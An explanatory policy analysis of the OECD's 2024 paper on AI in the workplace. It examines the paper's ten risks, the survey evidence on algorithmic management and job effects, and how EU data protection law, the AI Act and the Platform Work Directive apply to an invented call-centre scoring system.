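# The OECD's policy advice on trustworthy AI in the workplace

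## What the OECD paper says and how it uses the AI Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, published *Using AI in the workplace* on 15 March 2024. This fifteen-page policy paper applies the OECD AI Principles to jobs. The Principles, which OECD members adopted in 2019, are five short statements of what makes AI trustworthy. The paper covers ten risks, from job loss to weak dialogue between employers and unions. For each one, the OECD describes the risk, looks for gaps in existing law and policy, and lists measures that governments could take.

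The OECD views AI at work favourably. It cites its own surveys, in which most workers who use AI report better performance, and it calls a failure to adopt the technology a missed opportunity for productivity and job quality. It thinks governments have to deal with the ten risks to get those benefits.

### Who stands behind the paper

The AI Principles form the first half of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, but a government that adheres to one makes a political commitment to try to follow it. Decisions of the OECD Council, where the member governments sit, carry more weight because they bind every member that does not abstain.

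The 2024 paper ranks below both. The OECD published it under the responsibility of its Secretary-General, with a notice that the paper's opinions and arguments do not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries. The paper creates no duty for any government or employer, and it introduces each list of measures as "possible policy directions that countries may consider".

Much of the OECD's research on AI and jobs comes from its programme on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills (AI-WIPS), which the German Federal Government finances (OECD, 2024). The programme studies how AI affects labour markets, skills and social policy, and the OECD (2025) presents it as a way to help policy makers put the AI Principles into practice. It also holds international conferences, the fifth of which the OECD scheduled for 30 March to 1 April 2026.

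The 2024 paper may well be an AI-WIPS product, but the available documents do not settle the question. Its text never names the programme, and the OECD's online list of AI-WIPS publications stops in April 2023. The documents do support an indirect link through an older paper with a confusingly similar title, *Using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (Salvi Del Pero, Wyckoff and Vourch, 2022), which catalogued the ethical risks of AI at work. Its acknowledgements state that the study contributes to AI-WIPS and that Germany's labour ministry supports the programme. The 2024 paper does not list the 2022 paper among its five references, yet it repeats some of the earlier wording almost exactly, including four requirements for a good audit of an AI system (independent auditors, representative analysis, access to data, code and models, and attention to deliberate manipulation). Stefano Scarpetta,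 the OECD's director for employment, labour and social affairs, authorised the 2022 paper and is the contact for the 2024 one. The shared content and department do not prove that German money paid for both papers.

### Ten risks in three steps

For each risk, the OECD describes the risk, the policy gap, and possible policy directions. A policy gap can mean that no rule covers the risk, that a rule covers only some workers or some tools, or that nobody enforces a good rule. The OECD adds that the risks interact, so a measure against one will often help with others.

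The OECD first discusses automation and rising inequality. AI can displace workers, including skilled ones whom earlier machines did not displace, and its harms and benefits fall unevenly across groups. The OECD then discusses occupational health and safety, which includes mental strain as well as injury, followed by privacy breaches. It also covers bias and discrimination, such as when a hiring tool learns from a company's past decisions and repeats their prejudices.

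The section on lack of autonomy, agency and dignity is mostly about algorithmic management, which is software, with or without AI, that fully or partly automates managers' tasks of instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues cite evidence that warehouse systems often leave workers no say even over how they move their limbs. They also report that management is rarely fully automated and that human managers can generally overrule the software.

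Transparency and explainability have separate headings. Transparency means that people know an AI system is in use and what it is for, while explainability means that the people affected by its output can understand how the system reached it. For example, if software ranks the candidates for a promotion, a candidate who knows this has transparency, but has an explanation only after also learning something like that better English and three more years of experience would have changed the result.

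Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for what an AI system does. This gets difficult when one company develops the software, another supplies it and a third uses it, and even more so if the system keeps learning after it is sold. One common safeguard is a human "in the loop", who approves decisions, or "on the loop", who views and checks them. The OECD warns that a human in the loop may rubber-stamp what the software proposes.

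Another safeguard is the bias audit, which tests whether a system's results differ between groups such as men and women. Many vendors of hiring software apply the four-fifths rule, under which a system that selects 50 of every 100 male applicants must select at least 40 of every 100 female applicants. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues point out that a tool can pass and still assess one group poorly. If the examples of success used to train it were mainly men, it may select the best men and a mediocre set of women, in equal numbers, and the men will then do better at interview.

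The last heading is social dialogue, which means consultation and negotiation among employers, workers' representatives and, at times, governments. The OECD expects it to help with all the other risks. But AI can give an employer far more information than the union it negotiates with, and an employer could use monitoring data to obstruct organising.

On privacy, for example, the OECD expects that employers will collect more data on workers and job candidates because AI systems need it, such as data on their movements, heart rate, blood pressure and computer activity. Workers may not have consented to this, and they may worry that the employer will reuse the data for another purpose. Closer monitoring can also cause stress.

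In the gap step, the OECD finds that protection varies widely between its member countries and is incomplete even where it is strongest. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal information, but the OECD sees significant gaps in its enforcement. The regulation also leaves data protection in employment to each member state, so the rules differ across the EU. Most US states put very few limits on what data employers may collect.

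For the third step the OECD offers six possible directions:

- impact assessments and quality labels for privacy and security
- limits on collecting, using, inferring and disclosing workers' personal information
- duties to keep that information safe and handle it properly
- information for workers about what the employer collects and why
- rights to correct or delete sensitive data, opt out of its use or limit it, including through workers' representatives
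- quality labels and certificates for systems with good data protection

This list covers the gaps unevenly. Weak enforcement is the first fault the OECD finds with the GDPR, yet none of the six items strengthens enforcement, though the OECD does suggest stronger labour inspectorates under health and safety. Quality labels appear twice. The OECD does not rank the six items, estimate their costs or cite evidence that any of them works. The lists under the other headings are much the same, except that the OECD has survey evidence for worker consultation. The paper is useful as a checklist of things to look into, but a government that wants to choose between the measures will need other sources.

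### The five Principles

More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and research helped to prepare the AI Principles, and the OECD describes the result as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. By the time of the 2024 update, 47 jurisdictions including the European Union endorsed them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. In the 2019 wording, which the 2024 paper reprints, they come to this:

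1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by augmenting what people can do, including underrepresented groups and reducing inequalities.
2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, among them dignity, autonomy, privacy, non-discrimination and internationally recognised labour rights. They should also preserve the capacity of humans to decide.
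3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with AI, including at work, and should be able to understand its outcomes and challenge harmful ones.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should function properly, without unreasonable safety risks, even under foreseeable misuse. The 2019 text also puts two management duties here: traceability (records that let someone reconstruct how a decision came about) and continuous risk management.
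5. Accountability. AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respect of the other Principles, according to their roles.

"AI actors" includes organisations that deploy or operate AI. An employer that buys a hiring tool is therefore an AI actor, just like the company that developed it.

The second half of the Recommendation contains five recommendations to governments. Number 2.4 concerns the labour market and, in its current form, calls for training, support for displaced workers and a fair transition, "including through social dialogue". The OECD is not consistent about which items it calls the AI Principles. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) counts all ten items in the Recommendation, whereas the workplace paper reprints only the first five. Two of the ten risks in the workplace paper would fit better under 2.4.

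### Matching the risks to the Principles

The OECD writes that it used the Principles to identify the risks, but it does not show which risk goes with which Principle. The matches below are inferred from the Principles' 2019 wording. The last column compares them with the 2022 paper, which sorts its risks by Principle.

| Risk in the 2024 paper | Closest Principle | Other candidates | Place in Salvi Del Pero and colleagues |
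| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation and job displacement | 1, loosely | Recommendation 2.4 | Left to other reports, under 1 |
| Rising inequality | 1 | 2 (equality, fairness) | Left to other reports, under 1 |
| Occupational health and safety | 4 | 1 (well-being), 2 (dignity) | 4 |
| Privacy breaches | 2 | 4 (data security) | 2, with hacking of worker data under 4 |
| Bias and discrimination | 2 | 4 (risk management names bias) | 2 |
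| Lack of autonomy, agency and dignity | 2 | 1 (well-being) | 2 |
| Lack of transparency | 3 | None | 3 |
| Insufficient explainability | 3 | 4 (traceability) | 3 |
| Lack of accountability | 5 | 2 (human control), 3 (challenging outcomes) | 5, with challenges to decisions under 3 |
| Challenges to social dialogue | 1, loosely | 2 (labour rights), Recommendation 2.4 | Left to other reports, under 1 |

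Seven of the ten matches agree with the 2022 paper, which gives only indirect support for the other three. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues skip Principle 1 because other AI-WIPS reports deal with inclusivity, and the reports they refer to are about automation, the labour market, skills and social dialogue. This suggests that the OECD places these subjects under Principle 1, but it is weak evidence because the remark only explains which reports cover which topics.

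Automation fits the AI Principles badly. Principle 1 refers to augmenting human capabilities and reducing inequalities but does not mention people who lose their jobs. Social dialogue fits even less well, since none of the five Principles mentions consultation or bargaining. The labour rights in Principle 2 plausibly cover an employer who uses data against union organisers, but not the gaps the OECD describes: falling union membership and a lack of AI expertise among union staff.

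Principle 4 clearly applies to some health and safety risks, such as a robot injuring a co-worker. It is less clear whether it applies to stress from relentless monitoring, because the monitoring system may be working exactly as its designers intended. The 2022 paper nevertheless puts such pressure under Principle 4, and one of its examples shows how the pressure can lead to physical danger. The delivery company UPS used tracking systems to check that drivers wore their seatbelts, but many drivers, under pressure to beat their times, buckled the belts behind their backs.

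None of the ten headings in the 2024 paper is about robustness or security, which Principle 4 covers. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues include a few paragraphs on software bugs, attackers who corrupt training data, robot arms that a network connection exposes to hackers, and large stores of worker data that make any breach more harmful. A policy maker who worked only from the ten headings could easily overlook these risks.

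The OECD's *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* (2026) covers similar ground in six policy areas instead of the ten headings. It merges transparency, explainability and accountability, groups automation with productivity, skills and inclusiveness, and has no separate area for autonomy.

### What the 2024 update changed

The OECD Council revised the Principles on 3 May 2024, seven weeks after the workplace paper came out. The OECD had found them "fit for purpose overall" but wanted changes, largely because of generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. The Council had already rewritten the definition of an AI system in November 2023. It now means a machine-based system that works out from its input what predictions, recommendations, decisions or content to produce, and whose output can affect the physical world or a digital one. The EU's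 AI Act, which is legally binding, adopted the updated definition, although the Principles themselves are not binding.

Several of the May changes are relevant to work. Principle 2's title now includes fairness and privacy, and its clause on human control now uses the phrase "human agency and oversight". Under Principle 4, there should be ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD also moved traceability and risk management from Principle 4 to Principle 5 and added labour rights to the risks that AI actors should manage.

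None of this changes the main Principle for any risk. But bias and privacy, as matters of risk management, now have Principle 5 instead of 4 as their second choice, as does the traceability side of explainability. Social dialogue gains a little support, because an employer's risk management should now consider labour rights.

The change to Principle 3 may have the most practical effect. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by an AI outcome should be able to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The current text still calls for information that enables a challenge, but it calls for a plain account of the data, factors and logic only "where feasible and useful". The 2019 text also had qualifications (the information had to suit the context and the state of the art), so the difference is one of degree. Still, an employer who turns down a worker on software's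 advice now has more room to argue that a plain explanation was not feasible, and the Principle does not say who decides whether it was.

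## Establishing which risks are present in workplaces

A government that wants to act on the OECD's list first has to find out which of the ten risks its own workers face. The 2024 paper gives some evidence for most of them, but the quality of that evidence varies widely, and readers can easily mistake a percentage of one group for a percentage of all workers. It helps to check who answered, what they were asked, and what total each percentage refers to.

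### The 2022 surveys

Most of the paper's figures come from two surveys that the OECD commissioned in January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in finance and manufacturing in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) found that workers and employers were generally very positive about AI's effect on performance and working conditions. Four in five workers who used AI said it had improved their performance. But three in five workers feared losing their job to AI within ten years, and two in five expected it to lower wages in their sector.

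According to Green, Salvi del Pero and Verhagen in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, the polling firm reached employers by telephone and workers through online panels, whose members are paid to take surveys. The two samples are separate, and nothing in the method links the workers to the firms, so researchers cannot compare a worker's answers with those of that worker's employer. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ nevertheless described the samples as 5,300 workers "in 2,000 firms".

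A bigger problem is that the surveys cover only people who had a job after AI adoption, as Green and colleagues point out, so they miss anyone whom AI had put out of work. This probably makes the results too positive, though it is hard to say by how much.

"Improved performance" is also the worker's own judgement. In the research Green and colleagues reviewed, firms using AI were only slightly more productive than similar firms without it, although newer case studies of generative AI found larger gains. Both findings could be true, since a worker can get better at one task without raising the firm's output much.

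Workers' fears of lower wages also need careful interpretation, because they are forecasts. The OECD also ran case studies at 90 firms that had adopted AI. In 84% of them, interviewees said that the wages of the most affected workers had not changed, and in 15% they said wages had gone up. The firms are not representative, because the researchers could recruit them through personal contacts, but these reports of what had happened so far give little support to the fear of lower wages.

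A survey question can also be much narrower than the risk it is meant to illustrate. In the 2022 survey, most workers said AI had improved their autonomy, which meant control over the order in which they did their tasks. One in five said AI had reduced it, and this share was higher in the small group whose managers used AI to direct or assess them. The OECD's heading of autonomy, agency and dignity also covers the ability to contest an unfair decision, which a worker could easily lose while gaining control over the order of their tasks.

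### The total behind the 56%

In a chart in the 2024 paper, 56% of workers agree that they worry about their privacy, 24% strongly and 32% somewhat. The chart's title refers to workers at finance and manufacturing employers that use AI, but according to a note below the chart, the OECD asked only those who had reported that their employer's use of AI involved collecting data on them or their work.

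Suppose that 1,000 workers take such a survey and 400 of them report data collection. Then 56% of 400, or 224 people, are worried, which is 22% of the sample. If 800 had reported data collection, the same 56% would be 448 people, or 45% of the sample. (The 400 and 800 are made up for the example.)

Only 176 of the other 776 workers in the first case were asked whether they worry about privacy, so it does not follow that all 776 are unconcerned. Some of the 600 who were not asked may be monitored without knowing it.

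The average also combines different figures for the two sectors, which the OECD's *AI and work* reports as 62% in finance and 51% in manufacturing. Most workers who reported data collection also felt more pressure to perform because of it (62% in finance and 56% in manufacturing), and most thought it would lead to decisions biased against them (58% and 51%). This is decent evidence that many workers mind when their employer collects data, but a government would still need to know how many employers do so.

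### What managers said in 2024

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) comes closer to establishing which risks are present, using an OECD survey of employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Between June and August 2024, the polling company Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at 6,047 firms, all in workplaces of 20 or more people (Stan, 2026, *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*).

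The managers answered questions about 15 uses of software:

- Four are ways to instruct workers: allocating schedules, allocating activities, assigning clients and giving task instructions.
- Seven are ways to monitor them: completion of work, working time, speed, the content or tone of conversations, location, fatigue, and health and safety.
- Four are ways to evaluate them: setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard.

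A firm with any one of the 15 counts as an adopter. On that measure, adoption is highest in the United States, at 90%, and lowest in Japan, at 40%. The European countries range from 76% in Italy to 81% in France, with Germany and Spain both at 78%. The differences are much larger for particular uses, as these figures from the OECD and Stan show.

| Use of software | United States | Average of the four European countries |
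| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the 15 uses | 90% | 79% |
| Any tool to instruct workers | about 90% | 69% |
| Any tool to monitor workers | about 90% | 67% |
| Any tool to evaluate workers | 90% | 35% |
| Rewarding good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Monitoring the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Monitoring the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% |
| Keeping a performance leaderboard | about 50% | 7% |

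In Japan, 1% of firms use software to sanction workers and 8% use it to monitor conversations. The OECD gives an average of 14% for sanctioning across all six countries, but this average is of little use because it mixes one very high rate with several very low ones.

American firms also use more of these tools at once. About three-quarters of US managers said their firm had ten or more of the 15, whereas European firms typically have three to five. The share of Japanese firms with exactly one tool is unclear. The OECD gives it as 29% of Japanese firms, but Stan gives it as nearly a third of Japanese adopters, who are only 40% of the firms. If the OECD's wording is correct, almost three-quarters of Japanese adopters have a single tool.

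The OECD links the gap between the United States and Europe to differences in regulation. Some of the gap might also come from relying on managers' own answers, because managers in countries with strict rules have a reason not to admit to doubtful practices, but that could hardly explain a difference of 67% against 4%.

### Why other surveys find less

The OECD acknowledges that its overall adoption rates are high because its definition of algorithmic management is broad. The definition includes software that only collects data about workers, and "working time" is one of the 15 uses, so a firm could count as an adopter because it has an electronic clocking-in system or a simple rota program. The tools need not contain any AI, and according to Stan most do not, so the 79% is not the share of European firms that manage workers with AI.

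The research agency Visionary Analytics found a much lower figure in a study for the European Commission. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that, according to the study, about a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made. Desmarais also attributes to the OECD a finding about eight in ten "European companies", but the OECD surveyed only four European countries and left out the smallest workplaces.

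Counting firms also doesn't measure how many workers are affected. If a company of 200 people uses scheduling software for one team of 20, the OECD counts one adopter, although the software affects only 10% of the staff. Surveys of workers avoid this problem. In 2024 and 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked people in all EU countries about their own jobs, with 70,316 respondents according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. The centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that software sets the schedules of 24% of EU workers and allocates tasks to 21%. Digital systems track the working hours of 37%, and cameras monitor the activities of 14%. The centre treats monitoring as separate from algorithmic management, whereas the OECD puts them together.

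Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which draws on another survey of European workers, reports still lower figures. In that survey, 17% said that a computer program monitors their performance to a large or some extent, 16% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines when they work.

However, workers can only report what they know about. *Algorithmic management* describes a survey by the union federation UNI Europa in which 34% of respondents did not know whether their workplace used such tools. Most of them worked in information technology and telecommunications, where people are presumably better informed than average, although a union's survey is unlikely to reach a typical group of workers. The true share of workers under algorithmic management in Europe may well be higher than workers report, but it is surely far below 79%.

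### What managers cannot report for workers

Nearly two-thirds of the managers who use these tools reported at least one problem with them in their own workplace. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%). Managers also reported that they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations (27%) and that workers' physical and mental health was inadequately protected (27%). These answers relate to the OECD's headings on accountability, explainability and health. They carry some weight because managers have little reason to exaggerate the faults of software they use themselves, and 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions.

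Managers in the United States commonly believe that the tools reduce bias, while those in Europe and Japan are more likely to see no effect or an increase. These are managers' opinions, and measuring bias would require comparing the results for different groups of workers.

A manager also cannot say whether a worker lies awake over a performance score, feels unable to take a break or knows that software analyses the tone of a phone call. The 27% of managers who saw inadequate health protection were giving their own view of other people's health. The trade union body TUAC, in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), says the results confirm unions' long-standing warnings. The results do confirm the spread of monitoring in the United States, but for evidence of harm to workers TUAC has to rely on the surveys of workers that Milanez and colleagues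 cite, which link algorithmic management to more stress and lower job satisfaction.

### Jobs in the 2026 surveys

The OECD repeated its surveys of employers and workers in 2026, with over 8,000 employers and over 22,000 workers. The OECD page on the surveys lists 13 participating countries: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The summary of the OECD's *The employment impact of AI* gives the number as 14, but 13 is the better figure because the countries are named. In Belgium and Poland the OECD surveyed only workers, so the employers come from 11 countries.

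Preliminary findings do not suggest widespread job losses. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) ("AI rarely leads to layoffs") that 39% of employers that use AI increased their headcount over the past year and 11% reduced it. Nearly the same share of employers that do not use AI, 12%, reduced their headcount. Among employers that use AI, 71% expect it to have no effect on their headcount in the coming year.

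Early-career workers seem to be more exposed. Of the firms that linked job cuts to AI, 47% said the cuts affected beginners more than experienced staff. But only 11% of AI-using employers cut jobs at all, and only some of those gave AI as a reason, so the 47% represents at most about one in twenty employers that use AI.

These firms were also more likely to have paused hiring (38%) than to have laid people off (28%), while 31% did both. The distinction matters because a firm can hire fewer people than it otherwise would have and still truthfully report that its headcount grew. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, looked for this effect in Danish payroll records. By late 2025, firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind their earlier growth paths than other firms had. The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent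 staff, and it reflected reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The OECD, by contrast, sees a larger risk for people who work for large employers. In Denmark the effect was too small to show up in total employment.

American payroll data fit the concern about beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) maintains that its evidence does not show that AI is responsible for young people's worsening job prospects, because the trend began before ChatGPT and similar systems. The two findings are compatible, since AI could have reduced hiring in some US occupations without being the main reason why young people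 across the OECD struggle to find work.

In 2026, 16% of workers seriously feared losing their job to AI within a year. This doesn't show that workers have become less worried since 2022, when three in five feared losing their job to AI, because the earlier question covered ten years and the 16% counts only serious fear. The OECD also rewrote the questionnaires, added sectors beyond finance and manufacturing, and changed the countries surveyed. Only Austria, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States took part both times. A fair comparison would need the same question, put to finance and manufacturing workers in those five countries.

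The first findings from 2026 cover employment, hiring and job security, but not monitoring or privacy. The OECD's evidence on workers' privacy worries is still the survey from early 2022.

### What the 27% measures

According to the 2024 paper, occupations at the highest risk of automation account for about 27% of employment. Experts judged which of about 100 skills and abilities machines could easily take over, and RTÉ reports that a job counted as highest-risk if it used more than 25 of the ones they identified. The 27% is the share of people who work in such occupations, not a forecast of how many jobs will disappear.

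The 27% estimate uses a sharp cutoff, counting everyone in an occupation that uses 26 easily automated skills but no one in an occupation that uses 25. It also leaves out whether automation would be cheap enough to be worthwhile, whether customers would accept it, and how many new jobs it might create.

The figure is also old, based on 2019 employment data, and it fits the paper's argument poorly. The OECD stresses that AI, unlike earlier machines, threatens skilled workers who do non-routine mental work. Yet in the OECD (2023) chart behind the estimate, the countries most at risk are still those with a lot of manufacturing and routine tasks. A ministry could use the 27% to decide which occupations to watch, but payroll data are a much better guide to whether those occupations are losing jobs.

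### Company surveys, incident counts and other weak evidence

In its discussion of bias and discrimination, the OECD reprints figures from a 2022 IBM survey on the share of AI-using organisations that take no steps to reduce unintended bias. IBM sells AI systems and tools for checking them, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. A more serious problem is that the figures cover organisations that use AI for any purpose, and a firm that uses it only to predict when its machines need repair may have no reason to test for bias against women. The survey also measures whether organisations take precautions, not whether their systems discriminate. A government that wants to know whether hiring software discriminates needs results from actual hiring decisions.

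For health and safety, the OECD uses its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from news reports, to count incidents that caused physical or psychological harm to workers in each month of 2023. These reports can show that a kind of harm exists but not how common it is, because there is no count of the workers who were exposed to AI in the same month. If the number of incidents doubles, there may be twice as much harm, twice as many workers using AI or more journalists writing about it. Journalists are also likely to report that a robot crushed a worker's hand, but they usually don't report a warehouse worker's stress, which is probably far more common.

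The evidence on inequality and transparency also comes from people who are not necessarily exposed to the risk. For inequality, the OECD asked employers which groups AI helps or harms. They thought older and low-skilled workers were at greater risk and people with disabilities could benefit most. For transparency, the OECD cites a British survey in which only 17% of adults believed they could often or always tell when they were using AI. The survey covered adults in general, many of whom were presumably thinking of websites and phones. A worker may know that a chatbot is AI but not that software ranked the applicants for a promotion.

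## Checking whether existing law covers a system

Once a government knows that a risk is present, it has to find out whether the law already deals with it. The OECD answers this separately for each of its ten risks, often with a phrase like "there may be gaps", which is little help to an official with a particular product in mind. A more practical method is to take one system and ask five questions about each law that might apply:

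1. Does the law cover this technology?
2. Does it cover this worker?
3. Does it cover this decision?
4. What right or duty does it create?
5. Who enforces it, and from what date?

If the answer to any of the first three is no, the law does nothing for that worker against that system.

In an invented example, a call centre uses software that scores every call from 0 to 100. If a worker's average stays below 70 for two weeks, the software recommends a written warning, and after three warnings it recommends dismissal. A supervisor approves or rejects each recommendation. In the fixed-rules version, a manager wrote the formula, under which each call starts at 100 and loses 40 points if it lasts more than six minutes. In the machine-learning version, a vendor trained a model on thousands of recordings that supervisors had rated, and nobody wrote down what makes a call good.

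Five bodies of EU law could apply. One, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, covers people who get work through apps and websites, such as food couriers.

| Law | Technology | Worker | Decision | Main rights and duties | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Any software that uses personal data | Employees and the self-employed | Any use of the data, with extra rights for fully automated decisions | Information, risk assessment, human intervention | Data protection authorities, since 2018 |
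| AI Act (high-risk duties) | AI only | Employees and the self-employed | Hiring, evaluation, monitoring, promotion, dismissal | Human oversight, notice to workers | National market authorities, from December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | Automated monitoring and decision systems, with or without AI | People who work through platforms | Decisions that significantly affect them | Limits on data, explanations, human review | Data protection and other authorities, from December 2026 |
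| Anti-discrimination law | Any | Mainly employees and applicants | Hiring, pay, conditions, dismissal | No unequal treatment on protected grounds | Courts and equality bodies, long in force |
| Health and safety law | Any | Mainly employees | How the employer organises work | Risk assessment and prevention | Labour inspectorates, long in force |

### Data protection law and the supervisor's role

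The GDPR applies to both versions of the software, because a score attached to a named worker is personal data however the software produced it. It is less clear whether the GDPR's strongest protection covers the decision. That protection is for decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. As the European Union summarises it in the preamble to the Platform Work Directive, the person affected must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

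The call centre will say that its decisions are not solely automated, since a supervisor approves each one. That argument is good if the supervisor listens to the calls and rejects a third of the recommendations, but poor if the supervisor approves 60 recommendations in ten minutes. In the 2023 SCHUFA case on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The effect of the decision also matters. Dismissal is clearly significant, but a first written warning may not be.

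The same limit applies to the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the OECD cites in its discussion of explainability. A worker whose supervisor really does review each warning therefore probably can't use this right. The OECD also names trade secrets as a barrier to such information. The Court has since lowered that barrier by holding, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), that people can ask for the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data, and that an authority or court must weigh any claim of secrecy.

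A proposed change to the GDPR may open another gap, this one for vendors. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* criticises the proposal, which would make the definition of personal data depend more on who holds the data. A vendor that cannot readily identify the workers in its recordings might then use those recordings to train new management tools outside the GDPR. This is a critic's reading of a proposal, and courts might well interpret the new wording more strictly.

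### Why a lawful system can still set excessive targets

Suppose the call centre complies fully with the GDPR. It tells workers what it records and why, assesses the risks, keeps the data secure and deletes it after 90 days. Then it lowers the limit in the formula from six minutes to four. Someone who used to take ten calls an hour now has to take fifteen, with no pause between them. The software collects exactly the same data for the same declared purpose, so a data protection authority would have little to object to.

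The authority could still decide that some of the measurement is excessive, for example if the software logs every second of silence. But the employer could drop that measurement, keep the target and check it against weekly totals. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue more generally that a system can meet data protection requirements while imposing unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. They are labour lawyers arguing for new legislation, but this example supports their point.

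### Why software that is not AI escapes the AI Act

The AI Act shares the OECD's definition of AI, which requires a system to make inferences from its input, and the Act's recitals exclude systems that only follow human-written rules. The manager's formula is such a rule, so the fixed-rules version fails the first of the five questions. The Act then gives the worker no protection, even though the software recommends the same warnings and dismissals as the other version. According to Stan, the OECD warns that AI-specific rules may miss most of the tools in its employer survey.

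If the formula also deducts points when a worker leaves out the official greeting, the case is borderline, because checking for the greeting requires speech recognition, which is AI. Lawyers could argue about whether this makes the whole product an AI system. The employer could avoid the argument by dropping the greeting rule.

Distinguishing AI from other software makes sense if the concern is explainability, because a worker can understand "you lose 40 points after six minutes" without any help from the Act, whereas the trained model may be opaque even to the vendor. The distinction makes very little sense for concerns about pressure or unfair dismissal.

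### What the AI Act adds, and when

The machine-learning version does fall under the Act. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* lists performance evaluation, worker monitoring and decisions on promotion or termination among the uses the Act treats as high-risk. The vendor of such a system must document it, manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign competent people to oversee it. Under *Article 26*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system.

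None of these duties applies yet. The OECD wrote in March 2024, before the Act was in force. The duties for workplace systems were later due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the high-risk duties for these uses to 2 December 2027. In its proposal for the delay, the European Commission said that member states were late in designating authorities and that technical standards for high-risk systems were missing.

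The delay may last longer for some workers, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that this cut-off moved with the deadline. A call centre that buys its software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the high-risk duties applying.

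Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The model is therefore already illegal if it marks workers down for sounding bored. The ban does not apply if it judges their mood from a written transcript, because text is not biometric data.

Member states need not wait for 2027 either. Article 2(11) of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets them keep or adopt rules that are more favourable to workers. Spain, for instance, has since 2021 required companies to tell works councils about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions, whether the algorithm is a formula written by a manager or a trained model.

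### Does the AI Act mention explainability?

The OECD says that neither the AI Act nor the 2023 US executive order on AI mentions explainability, but the AI Act does. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, and a recital on the Act's general principles uses the word "explainability".

The OECD may have relied on an older draft of the AI Act. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out that the Commission's original proposal gave no individual rights to people affected by AI systems, while the version Parliament approved in March 2024 did. Parliament voted in the same week that the OECD published its paper.

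The right is fairly narrow. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so the supervisor's approval would not defeat a claim. But an employer might satisfy Article 86 with something like "the score counted for most of the decision, and your calls were rated low for clarity", without explaining how the model rates clarity. The OECD was wrong about the text but had reason to doubt the law would make such systems explainable.

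It is also unclear when the right begins. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the article has applied since August 2026. But the article only concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An employer could therefore reasonably argue that it does not have to give an explanation until December 2027.

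### If the worker finds the calls through a platform

If the worker takes the same calls at home, through an app that offers them one at a time, the Platform Work Directive covers the worker. It also covers both versions of the software, because its definitions refer to automated systems rather than to AI.

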